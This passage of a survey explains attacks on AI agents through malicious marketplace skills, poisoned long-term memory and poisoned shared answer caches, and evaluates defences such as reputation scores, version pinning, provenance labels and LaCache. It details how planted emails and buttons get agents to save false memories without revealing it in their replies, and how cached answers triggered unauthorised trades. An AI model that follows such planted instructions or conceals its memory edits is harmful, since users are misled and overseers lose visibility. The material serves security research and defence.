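Agents can also install skills, which are packages of instructions, code and other files for a particular kind of task. Once a user has installed one, the agent can use it in later tasks without asking again. ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. Early in 2026, Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. The count later rose to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

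Other counts differ widely. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting each skill once however many versions it had. That count is certainly too low, because the researchers didn't have time to check everything their software flagged. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another team attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The problem has also outlasted that early campaign. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covered a new report by the security company Acronis.

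Most of these malicious skills probably never had an honest record. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, which carried the harmful step. The twelve accounts behind these skills chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings, so the ratings were poisoned records.

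Some skills started out harmless and became harmful later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to Zenity Labs. Some of those downloads may have been of harmless versions, and attackers have faked download counts in other cases.

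In a test in June 2026, the security company AIR changed a skill's behaviour without editing the skill. Its file told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that AIR waited until the skill had passed review and then replaced what was at that address. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents.

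The software that runs agents often adds to the problem by treating installed skills as trustworthy. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source agents and found 104 flaws through which a skill's text could cause harm, for example by running a command. When the researchers gave the agents the same text as an ordinary prompt, only 33 of the 104 flaws still led to harm. Where the software used a skill's origin at all, it did so to grant permission. OpenClaw, for instance, has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without the user's approval.

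### What a reputation score predicts

A marketplace can reduce a publisher's history to a number. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a widely used formula in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002):

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good acts and s is the number of bad ones. The score estimates the chance that the next act will be good. The formula assumes that each act has the same unknown chance of being good and that, before any acts are observed, every value of that chance is equally likely. A newcomer therefore scores 1/2.

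Suppose a tool has performed 998 good acts and no bad ones, giving it a score of 999/1,000, or 0.999. If it then turns harmful, its score after s bad acts is 999/(1,000 + s). The score is exactly 0.9 after 110 bad acts, so a system that trusts any tool scoring at least 0.9 will stop trusting this one only after the 111th. Koi's lowest estimate for postmark-mcp is 3,000 emails a day, and at that rate the publisher would have collected 111 emails in under an hour.

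The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Suppose the system multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.95 each time the tool acts. A long run of good acts then adds up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which approaches 20, so the score can't rise above 21/22. After one bad act the totals are 19 good and 1 bad, and after two they are 18.05 and 1.95.

| History | Score with all evidence kept | Score with fading evidence |
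|---|---|---|
| 998 good acts | 0.999 | 0.955 |
| then 1 bad act | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| then a 2nd bad act | 0.997 | 0.866 |
| then 10 good acts | 0.997 | 0.901 |

When older evidence fades, two bad acts are enough for a tool to lose its trusted status, but ten good ones restore it. A patient attacker can avoid losing it at all, because a tool that commits one bad act in every 35 never falls below a trust score of 0.9, even if somebody detects and reports every bad act. This is still better than keeping all evidence, which would let a tool misbehave nearly one time in ten without falling below 0.9.

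Detection is a bigger weakness than the arithmetic suggests. Each email that postmark-mcp copied still reached its intended recipient, so a system that rated deliveries would have counted the theft as good behavior and raised the tool's score.

The formula also assumes that the same actor, with the same motives, performs every act. In August 2026 attackers put a credential-stealing worm into keyv, an established storage library on npm, and it spread to many other packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that one company verified 353 poisoned versions across 79 packages, and that broader counts were much higher. The packages' earlier records reflected the work of their maintainers, who had not written the harmful releases. An actor's motives can also change, and a good record gives attackers more reason to steal or buy an account.

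Even an accurate score can lead a pipeline to trust a tool too much when one bad act can do great harm. Suppose that skipping a check saves $1 and that a bad act costs $10,000. With a score of 0.999, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.001 × $10,000, or $10, so the check is worth keeping. The tool would need more than 9,998 good acts and no bad ones before skipping the check saved money. If a bad act cost only $100, the expected loss at the same score would be 10 cents, and skipping the check would make sense after far fewer good acts.

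A publisher with a ruined score can also start again under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued that when new names are free, people have to distrust newcomers, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Under the formula with all evidence kept, a new account needs only eight good acts to reach a score of 0.9. ClawHub required even less during the early 2026 campaign, since anyone whose account was more than a week old could publish. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees and identities that each person can obtain only once. Either would make it harder to start over, but a fee would also keep out some hobbyists.

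### The case for using reputation

Most publishers are honest and nobody can inspect every tool, so a good record is a sensible reason to prefer one tool over another. The prospect of losing that record also gives publishers a reason to behave. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on this in proposing how AI agents should hand tasks to one another. An agent whose reputation exceeds a threshold could earn standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. If its reputation score suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions at once.

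In the proposal, Tomašev and colleagues anticipate several of the problems above. An agent could build up its score by accepting only easy tasks, so they suggest separate, signed credentials for particular skills. They also suggest that agents put down a deposit that they would lose for bad work. This makes it costly to abandon a name, but it deters theft only if the deposit is worth more than what the thief can take.

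Limiting standing permissions to low-stakes tasks is consistent with the arithmetic, and it would have excluded postmark-mcp, since Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email as an example of an irreversible act. But the stakes can be hard to judge. The Deadbugz server offered text formatting, which looks harmless and reversible. The danger came from what else an agent reading its descriptions could access, so a system that judged the tool only by its stated job would have wrongly classed it as low-stakes.

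### Pinning a version, and the fixes it delays

Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers published harmful versions of AsyncAPI packages on npm in July 2026, and that these reached users through normal updates. A stable release followed 24 minutes after a test release with the same harmful code, which left little time for anyone to warn others. Pinning means accepting one exact version of a tool and refusing others until somebody approves them, so a project with pinned versions would have kept the old ones.

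Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of a tool's approved description and checking it before use. Fogel wants the software to ask for the user's approval again when a description changes. Detecting the change would have exposed both the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz, since each depended on replacing the first description with a second.

A pin protects only against changes to the content it covers. It would not have caught AIR's skill, because the instructions at the web address changed while the file stayed the same. A remote server can also change its code without changing its description. If the pinned version is already harmful, pinning keeps it in use.

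Pinning a tool to one version also blocks security fixes. Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run an untrusted project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Versions before 2.0.65 let a malicious project steal data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before that same point. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* gives these flaws severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5. A team that had pinned version 1.0.110 as a precaution would have kept both flaws.

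As a compromise, a team can impose a waiting period, adopting new versions automatically but only after they have been public for some time. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September and Snyk reported it on 25 September, so a one-week wait would have ended a day too soon. A two-week wait would have been long enough, but it would also delay each security fix by two weeks. The team could exempt urgent fixes, but an attacker can call a harmful release an urgent fix.

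### Signatures, reviews and narrower permissions

Under a proposal called ETDI, each provider would sign its tool definitions, number every version and declare the permissions the tool needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that the scheme depends on reliably tying signatures to identities. If users' software had stored Postmark's public key, it could have recognised the npm package as an impostor. A signature might also stop a thief who had taken over a publishing account but did not have the signing key. It could not stop an author from signing a harmful update to their own tool.

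Someone therefore has to examine what changed. This would have been easy for postmark-mcp, because Snyk found that the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was a single line, which added a hidden recipient to every email. Such a line is hard to justify, and reviewing only the changes is much less work than reviewing a whole program.

Automated review of skills has a poorer record. Since July 2026, an attacker has published fake copies of popular coding skills in a campaign called TrojanPony. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one copy was still on a marketplace after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) counts 487 public repositories with the harmful files on 26 November. Twenty of these repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker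 had used a stolen access token to reach them. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, describes other skills written to mislead the reviewer.

Narrower permissions can limit the damage when review fails. A tool or agent that only formats text, for example, needs no access to passwords. But what postmark-mcp did was only slightly different from what it was permitted to do. The code Snyk published shows that the tool sent the hidden copy through Postmark's own service, so a firewall that let it contact only Postmark would not have stopped it.

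A limit would have helped only if it covered the recipients. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a separate program holds the user's credentials and performs only the operation the user approved. If the approval listed every recipient, that program would not have sent the hidden copy. The WhatsApp attack would be harder to stop this way, because the agent itself proposed the wrong recipient and the user confirmed it.

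## AI assistants told to remember a trusted source

A false entry in an assistant's long-term memory can keep affecting answers after the web page or email that supplied it is gone. A harmful tool stops working when the user removes it, but the user may not know that a false entry exists. Security researchers demonstrated such attacks on chatbots in 2024, and by early 2026 ordinary companies were trying something similar on their own readers.

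### How an assistant remembers

A language model doesn't change as people talk to it, so it starts each session with no record of earlier ones. The software around it saves text and adds it to the prompt in later sessions. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a list of saved facts that the user can view. OpenClaw keeps plain-text files in the agent's workspace. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own agents, extracts facts from conversations and stores them in a database that it searches by meaning.

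*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing to memory. In ChatGPT and similar assistants, the model selects what to save during the conversation. With Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Any harmful text is already in the conversation by the time that program runs.

OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes two core files that normally load at the start of every session, and daily notes that the agent searches only when needed. A false entry in a core file therefore reaches every later conversation, while one in the daily notes matters only if a search finds it.

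A memory that serves as a trust record is tied to the user's account, applies to almost any later conversation and often never expires. Its weakest part is the control over who can write it. Outsiders cannot write to memory directly, but the assistant saves things it has read, so anyone who can get it to read a web page or an email has some influence over what it stores.

### How a web page becomes a fact about the user

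Suppose a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever setting up a monitor. The assistant reads the page and later condenses the session into a note, which records the workflow as part of how the user sets up monitors. In the next session, the model receives only the note, which doesn't show that the instruction came from a web page rather than the user.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how often it happens. In one set of tests with a small model, the saved memory presented outside text as the user's own history, or as something equally authoritative, in 99.0% of cases, but it led to an unauthorised action in only 8.3%. A test that looked only for harmful actions would therefore have missed most of the problem.

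Condensing the text also weakens filters, because it tends to remove the suspicious wording they detect. When a larger model wrote the notes, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of 30 invented cases, and a filter for prompt injection made no difference. A broader content filter cut the rate to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions.

### Companies that asked to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting memories in people's AI assistants for marketing. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in some emails. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favor it in future conversations.

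Microsoft's researchers found these prompts while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They counted over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons, including a package on npm, probably helped the practice spread.

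These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or how often the memory changed an answer. It does show an assistant whose saved memories listed a fictional website as a trusted source after a click. It also reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot. The worst harm in the report, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on biased advice, is hypothetical. The count of 31 companies is probably too low, since a button on a web page would appear in this data only if somebody emailed its link.

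A planted memory is harder for the public to scrutinise than a search ranking, which anyone can look at and complain about. It changes the answers one person gets, in private, when that person has asked only for a summary. The companies might still say that this is just a new kind of search-engine optimisation, a comparison Microsoft also makes, but as a criticism.

This kind of memory may also cover more than the company intended. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, so an assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative may give a stranger's comment the same weight as the company's own pages.

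Microsoft says Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. Separating instructions from content may help less here than with an instruction hidden in an email, because the link puts its text in the box where the user normally types. Software that used the text's location to identify its source would treat the company's prompt as the user's own. It could avoid this by not saving memories from text that a link filled in.

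Microsoft also advises users to check where such links lead and to review their saved memories from time to time. It gives administrators searches that find links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches help find past cases, but a marketer can easily evade them by choosing other words.

### One email, followed to a later answer

Two experiments measured some of the rates missing from Microsoft's report, although both used attacks tuned to succeed. Pulipaka and colleagues hid requests to save false memories in documents, testing 700 combinations of document and goal. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving 15 of the 200 meant to change an agent's actions. When a false memory was retrieved in a later session, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

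The second experiment, from July 2026, followed each false memory through every stage. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that read their users' email, and trained a model, MemGhost, to write the attacker's messages. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback from the victim's agent.

Each case had an inbox of ordinary emails plus the attacker's, a false memory to plant, and a question for the user to ask in a later session. The false memories concerned health and safety, money, the reliability of information, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Of the 108 cases, the team used 52 for training and 56 for testing. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the memory, its visible reply did not reveal this, and its later answer reflected the false memory.

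The team ran the cases in two modes. In one, a user asked the agent to go through the inbox. In the other, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present. The main tests used six models, running in OpenClaw or in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. Three of them show the range:

| Model | Inbox check | Memory saved | Not revealed in reply | Acted on later | All three |
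|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | scheduled | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | user asked | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | scheduled | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | user asked | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | scheduled | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | user asked | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 did well when a user was present because it tended to print its working in the reply, including the change to its memory. An agent that left its working out of the reply would have hidden the attack better.

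The same emails worked on two other agents running GPT-5.4. In scheduled checks, the full attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. The success rate was 85.7% when the researchers replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, so the weakness doesn't depend on one way of storing memories.

Cruder attacks did much worse. Emails that simply asked the agent to quietly save something never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, though they succeeded in 78.6% of scheduled checks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Sonnet 4.6 also resisted most of Pulipaka and colleagues' attempts, yet it saved nearly three-quarters of MemGhost's memories in scheduled checks. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

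The high rates need some discounting. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a memory placed directly in storage changed the agent's behavior. If none of the other 92 would have worked, the 87.5% for GPT-5.4 would correspond to about 47% of the original set (0.875 × 108/200). The researchers also assumed that the emails had reached the inbox, but a spam filter might have stopped some of them. No real users took part, so "not revealed" means that an AI judge found no sign of the attack in the reply.

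### Which defences helped

The simplest and most effective defence in the study was to add a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and what it had done.

| Agent and model | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, report requested | Memory still saved, report requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
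| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The request usually led the assistant to reveal the attack, but it left the false memory in place. It protects a user who reads the report, recognises the problem and deletes the entry, but it doesn't help in a scheduled check that sends no reply. Even when asked, Sonnet 4.5 gave no sign of the attack in a quarter of cases, so it would be safer for the software that saves the memory to notify the user itself.

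Three existing defences were less effective. DataSentinel, a filter that inspects incoming text, missed 91.6% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent did during a task, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw but 40.4% of those on the Claude Code SDK. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases.

Some security companies would rather inspect each memory before the software stores it. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, Forcepoint proposes a risk score for every entry. Such a score could catch openly harmful instructions, but a sentence such as "the user prefers this supplier" is harmful only if it's false. *MemPoison* (2026) also found records that pass a check when saved but do harm later, when the agent retrieves them together or meets a particular trigger.

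### Labels that the model cannot rewrite

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that a memory's authority should depend on its recorded origin, because an attacker can reword a memory until it looks harmless. OpenClaw's documentation from October 2026 describes such a system. Each memory is labeled as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source. Ordinary code assigns the label and stores it apart from the text, so adding text that attributes a memory to the owner doesn't give it more authority.

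After the agent reads a web page, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes as untrusted until the user's next message. The agent may store and search untrusted notes, but the software never promotes them to the core files or adds them to a prompt without being asked. It also promotes nothing from scheduled checks, where MemGhost generally did best.

However, the labels depend on each tool declaring that its results came from the network, so text from a mail program that failed to do this could pass as the agent's own. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, the rules also do not stop a tool with the right access from writing to files directly. MemGhost's emails often worked this way, by getting the agent to edit its own memory files.

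Xu and colleagues go further and stop memories from granting permissions. In their design, a memory from an outside source can support an action that only reads information. Sending an email, buying something or changing a password requires the user's confirmation, which the platform records separately. A fixed rule compares the action's risk with the trustworthiness of the least trustworthy memory behind it.

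In the researchers' tests, the rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and still allowed the actions that users had confirmed. This result follows partly from the design, because the rule refuses any high-risk action without a confirmation. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on accurate labels. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of 10% of actions, 11.2% did. Missing labels were less dangerous because the system refuses actions by default when it lacks the information to approve them. With 20% of the origin labels missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

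The software must label the text with its origin before condensing it. A filter that looked for signs of origin afterwards did not change the success rate in any of the four sets of tests, because the condensed notes no longer contained those signs.

A rule that memories can't grant permissions would stop a false memory from authorising a payment, but it wouldn't stop the biased advice that worried Microsoft, because an assistant needs no permission to recommend a supplier. The assistant could help by naming the saved memory behind a recommendation and where that memory came from.

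### Asking, showing and deleting

Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the user before sensitive writes to memory, though they did not test this. Experience with coding assistants suggests that many users would agree without much thought, and a request to remember a supplier looks much less alarming than a request to run a dangerous command. The confirmation request would probably work best if it appeared only for text from outside and showed the exact sentence to be saved and its source. It also suits assistants that save memories during a conversation better than those that save them afterwards, when the user may have left.

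A list of saved memories does not interrupt the user, but few people are likely to read it regularly. A false preference also looks much like a real one, especially months later. Showing the date and origin of each entry would give users something to check.

An entry may remain after a user tries to delete it. According to VS Code's documentation, asking the agent to forget a memory stored on GitHub only downvotes it, and users have to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently. OpenClaw has a command that removes memories derived from a chosen session, but it can miss paraphrases and copies kept elsewhere.

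Other systems keep old facts and mark them as no longer valid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five memory systems enforced such marks. Each system was given a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. None enforced revocation in every case. Two returned both policies with the withdrawn one ranked higher, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

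An origin label would not have helped, because both policies came from the organisation. The withdrawn one was a stale record. Shen and colleagues propose checking whether a memory is still valid each time the agent reads it. This worked where the system exposed the mark or the two policies visibly conflicted.

### Why expiry alone fails

Expiry should remove a false memory even if nobody notices that it is false. GitHub's Copilot Memory, which stores facts about software projects and their programmers' preferences, deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. But GitHub says the 28 days may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry.

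Before Copilot uses a stored fact about a project, it compares the lines of code cited in support of the fact with the current code. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts, and the agents consistently found and corrected them. The test was fairly easy, because the planted facts contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Copilot can't check a user's preference against code, so it relies on its "best judgment".

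A false preference that passes this check can last a very long time. Suppose there is a chance p that Copilot uses it on any given day, independently of other days, and let q = 1 − p. The average wait until 28 unused days in a row is

(1 − q^28) / (p × q^28)

If p, the chance that a memory is used on a given day, is 1/7, or about one use a week, the memory lasts 517 days on average. If p is 2/7, it lasts about 118 years. The most influential false memories are the least likely to expire because each use renews them. Ghost domains survived through the same kind of renewal.

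An agent that acts on a poisoned memory can also create new copies of it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one harmful instruction in each of a series of simulated work histories and followed it through five memory systems. When an agent acted on the instruction, the system could save that session as a new memory, which made the instruction look like established practice. With the stronger of two attacks, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction got it at least partly from a new or rewritten entry, so deleting the original on schedule would not have protected those sessions.

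OpenClaw blocks one route to such copies by marking recalled text so that the software cannot save it again as a new memory. However, frequent recall still helps a note get promoted to core memory. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, 24% of a note's basic score for promotion depends on how often it has been recalled. Untrusted notes are ineligible whatever their score, but a false note with the wrong label would benefit from every recall.

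Ordinary use dilutes false memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any of the five systems, and none in one of them. But in the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of the simulated histories still had at least one affected task.

If a memory's expiry date were set from the user's last confirmation, the agent could not extend it by using the memory. Any copies would need to keep the original's expiry date. Genuine preferences would expire too, and the user would have to confirm them again.

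## Shared answer caches: one user's answer served to another

A false memory usually misleads only the user whose assistant saved it. Many AI services also keep a store of past answers shared by all users, and an attacker who gets a bad answer into that store can have it served to people who asked harmless questions.

### How a semantic cache works

Running a large model is slow and expensive, and people often ask the same thing in different words. A semantic cache stores the answer to one question and reuses it for later questions with a similar meaning.

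When a question arrives, a small embedding model turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cache finds the stored question with the closest vector. If the similarity reaches a threshold, written τ, the cache returns the stored answer without running the main model. Otherwise the main model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer. The highest possible similarity is 1, and researchers often set τ at 0.8.

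Agents can also reuse tool calls or whole plans. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) reports that adapting plans from similar earlier tasks cut costs by about 50% and delays by 27%, with little loss of accuracy.

A cached answer is a trust record that covers any question with roughly the same meaning as the original. Anyone who can ask a question can create one, and it applies to everyone who shares the cache until it expires or newer entries displace it.

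Microsoft says that Azure, its cloud service, checks the cache before the request reaches the model. If it finds a match, the model doesn't run and so can't refuse the request. A filter on incoming text may still run, but it will pass the victim's innocent question. Microsoft warns that cached answers can be "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe" for the current request and suggests adding a content-safety check. It also recommends ignoring the system message, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, when comparing questions. An answer written under one set of instructions could then reach a user whose session has different ones.

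Sharing a cache makes these skipped checks more dangerous. When a user tricks a chatbot into saying something harmful, normally only that user sees the output, so providers tolerate some of these tricks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that a shared cache can serve the same output to other users.

### Who shares a cache

Sharing makes the cache worthwhile, because one person rarely asks the same question twice. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caching, and Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describes a similar feature.

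Wu and colleagues explain that each cloud customer builds the cache into its own application. A poisoned entry in one company's chatbot would therefore reach only that chatbot's users, not another company's customers, even though *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cloud caches as shared between tenants.

Azure developers can divide a cache further by user or group, but this is optional. Microsoft's example separates entries by subscription (registered caller) and keeps them for 60 seconds. A chatbot that makes all its calls under one subscription would still share cached answers among its users. An application avoids this problem if it keeps a separate cache for each user or has no semantic cache.

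### Why a useful cache is easy to fool

A semantic cache has to treat similar questions as the same, or it would save little. Zhang and colleagues argue that this also makes it easy to attack. They contrast semantic caches with cryptographic hashes, like the one Codex uses to detect changed hooks. Changing one bit of the input to such a hash should flip each output bit with 50% probability, so an attacker learns nothing from getting close to the right input. With an embedding model, a small change in the text usually moves the vector only a little, so an attacker can approach a target gradually.

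They also prove a lower bound on the share of hits that return a wrong answer:

Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[right] / h

Here h is the share of questions that match a stored entry, and Pr[right] is the share for which that entry's answer would be right. Suppose 40 of 100 questions match, and the stored answer would be right for 30 of the 100. Even if all 30 are among the matches, the other 10 matches get a wrong answer, so the error rate among matches is at least 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 25%.

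The bound is correct but proves less than the argument about hashes. If h is no larger than Pr[right], the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't rule out a conservative cache that never returns a wrong answer. The bound also describes the mix of questions that happens to arrive, not how easily an attacker can create a false match.

Some newer caches let the operator set an error budget, a maximum share of wrong answers. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), a cache whose threshold is calibrated only once can exceed that budget when the questions change over time. An attacker's questions are unlike those used for calibration, so a budget that holds for ordinary traffic offers little assurance against an attack.

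### What the attacks achieved

To measure the risk, Zhang and colleagues took 50 ordinary questions from a public dataset and prepared a malicious query to match each. For each pair, they sent the malicious query, let the system store the model's answer, and then asked the ordinary question. The cache was GPTCache, a widely used open-source program, with τ set to 0.8.

With the stronger of two attack methods, 86.9% of the ordinary questions matched the planted entry and 81.1% received an answer that showed the attacker's influence. Hit rates were 80.6% on Amazon's service and 88.3% on Azure. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

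A second test used agents whose cache stored tool calls and their results. The planted entry matched in 90.6% of cases, and the agents' choice of the correct tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. This is close to the rate expected if they chose correctly only when the cache missed (0.094 × 0.932 ≈ 8.8%). Every case used the same harmful request, which the researchers had already confirmed would get past the model's safeguards, so the test gives little evidence of how often a model would refuse.

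Keeping the embedding model secret helps somewhat. When the researchers prepared queries on the same model that the cache used, 92% to 94% matched. When they used a different model, 50% to 87% matched, and the rate was higher when the two models were similar.

Zhang and colleagues also built a financial agent that could place trades. The attacker's query led the agent to produce an order to sell 5,000 shares, which the cache stored as part of the answer. Another user's request for investment advice based on recent news then matched that entry, and the shares were sold from that user's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trade. The agent wrote the harmful entry itself, so the attacker never edited the cache. A cache that refused to store answers containing actions would have prevented the sale, though it could still have returned bad advice.

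Wu and colleagues found that an attack can work without knowledge of the embedding model. In 500 attempts per setting, the attack succeeded on average 82% of the time on Amazon's service, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba's. On GPTCache, 95.7% of rephrased versions of a target question also returned the planted answer.

An honest answer already cached for another user's very similar question provides some protection, because a new question may match that entry instead of the poisoned one. In the tests, attacks succeeded less often as these honest entries became more similar to the target question. Popular questions are the most attractive targets, but they are also the most likely to have an honest answer in the cache.

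Expiry offers limited protection because an attacker can plant the entry again each time it expires. Wu and colleagues estimate that doing this under Alibaba's default lifetime of 10 seconds would take about 8,600 requests a day and cost about $0.90.

The team attacked only applications it had set up itself. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation, while Amazon and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared.

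### Checking a cached answer before serving it

Running the same safety checks on cached answers as on new ones would solve only part of the problem. A content filter could catch a phishing link or dangerous instructions, but it may miss an answer that is harmless in itself and wrong for the question. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the world's highest mountain and receives a description of Mount Fuji.

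One proposed defense checks how well the stored answer fits the new question. A small language model calculates how surprising the answer is as a reply, and the system rejects answers that are too surprising. Depending on the attack, the check scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Three existing filters that looked only at the attacker's query averaged between 0.37 and 0.53. The new check is weaker on matters of opinion, because an advertisement for an obscure headset is a natural reply to a question about the best headset.

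Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, compare the stored answer with the beginning of a new one. An attacker can word the planted query freely but has no control over how the model would answer the victim's question. LaCache works as follows:

1. It stores each answer with a vector for its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. When a new question matches a stored one, a fast draft model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer.
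3. If the two openings are similar enough, LaCache serves the stored answer.
4. If not, the main model answers the question, reusing the draft where it can.

The table shows how often each check let a planted answer through, counting only attacks in which the model had produced the harmful answer the attacker wanted. The first attack is by Zhang and colleagues, and the other three are strengthened versions of attacks by Wu and colleagues.

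| Check | Collision attack | Direct request | Prompt injection | False background text | Honest matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Fit between question and answer | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| AI judge reading the query | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

The check on fit did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, probably in part because the attackers' queries were optimised to read naturally. LaCache also resisted attackers who knew how it worked and tried to match both the question and the opening of the answer, with at most 4 of 200 attempts succeeding.

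### What LaCache guarantees

LaCache is mathematically guaranteed to catch the attack with a probability of at least 1 − p₂ if the harmful answer differs substantially in meaning from the honest one and enough of that difference appears in the opening. Here p₂ is the highest chance that two clearly different texts count as a match. Liang and colleagues found no such matches among 500 random pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

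The second assumption allows the opening to contain less of the difference as answers get longer. The distance between the openings must exceed

ε^(n − k) × the distance between the full answers

where k is the number of tokens checked, n is the length of the shorter answer, and ε is a constant below 1. Take ε = 0.99 and k = 20 as an invented example. For a 40-token answer, the openings must retain at least 82% of the difference (0.99^20), but for a 300-token answer only 6% (0.99^280). The formal guarantee can therefore become very weak for long answers. The openings did retain nearly all of the difference in the experiments, but in more than half of the pairs at least one answer was no longer than 20 tokens.

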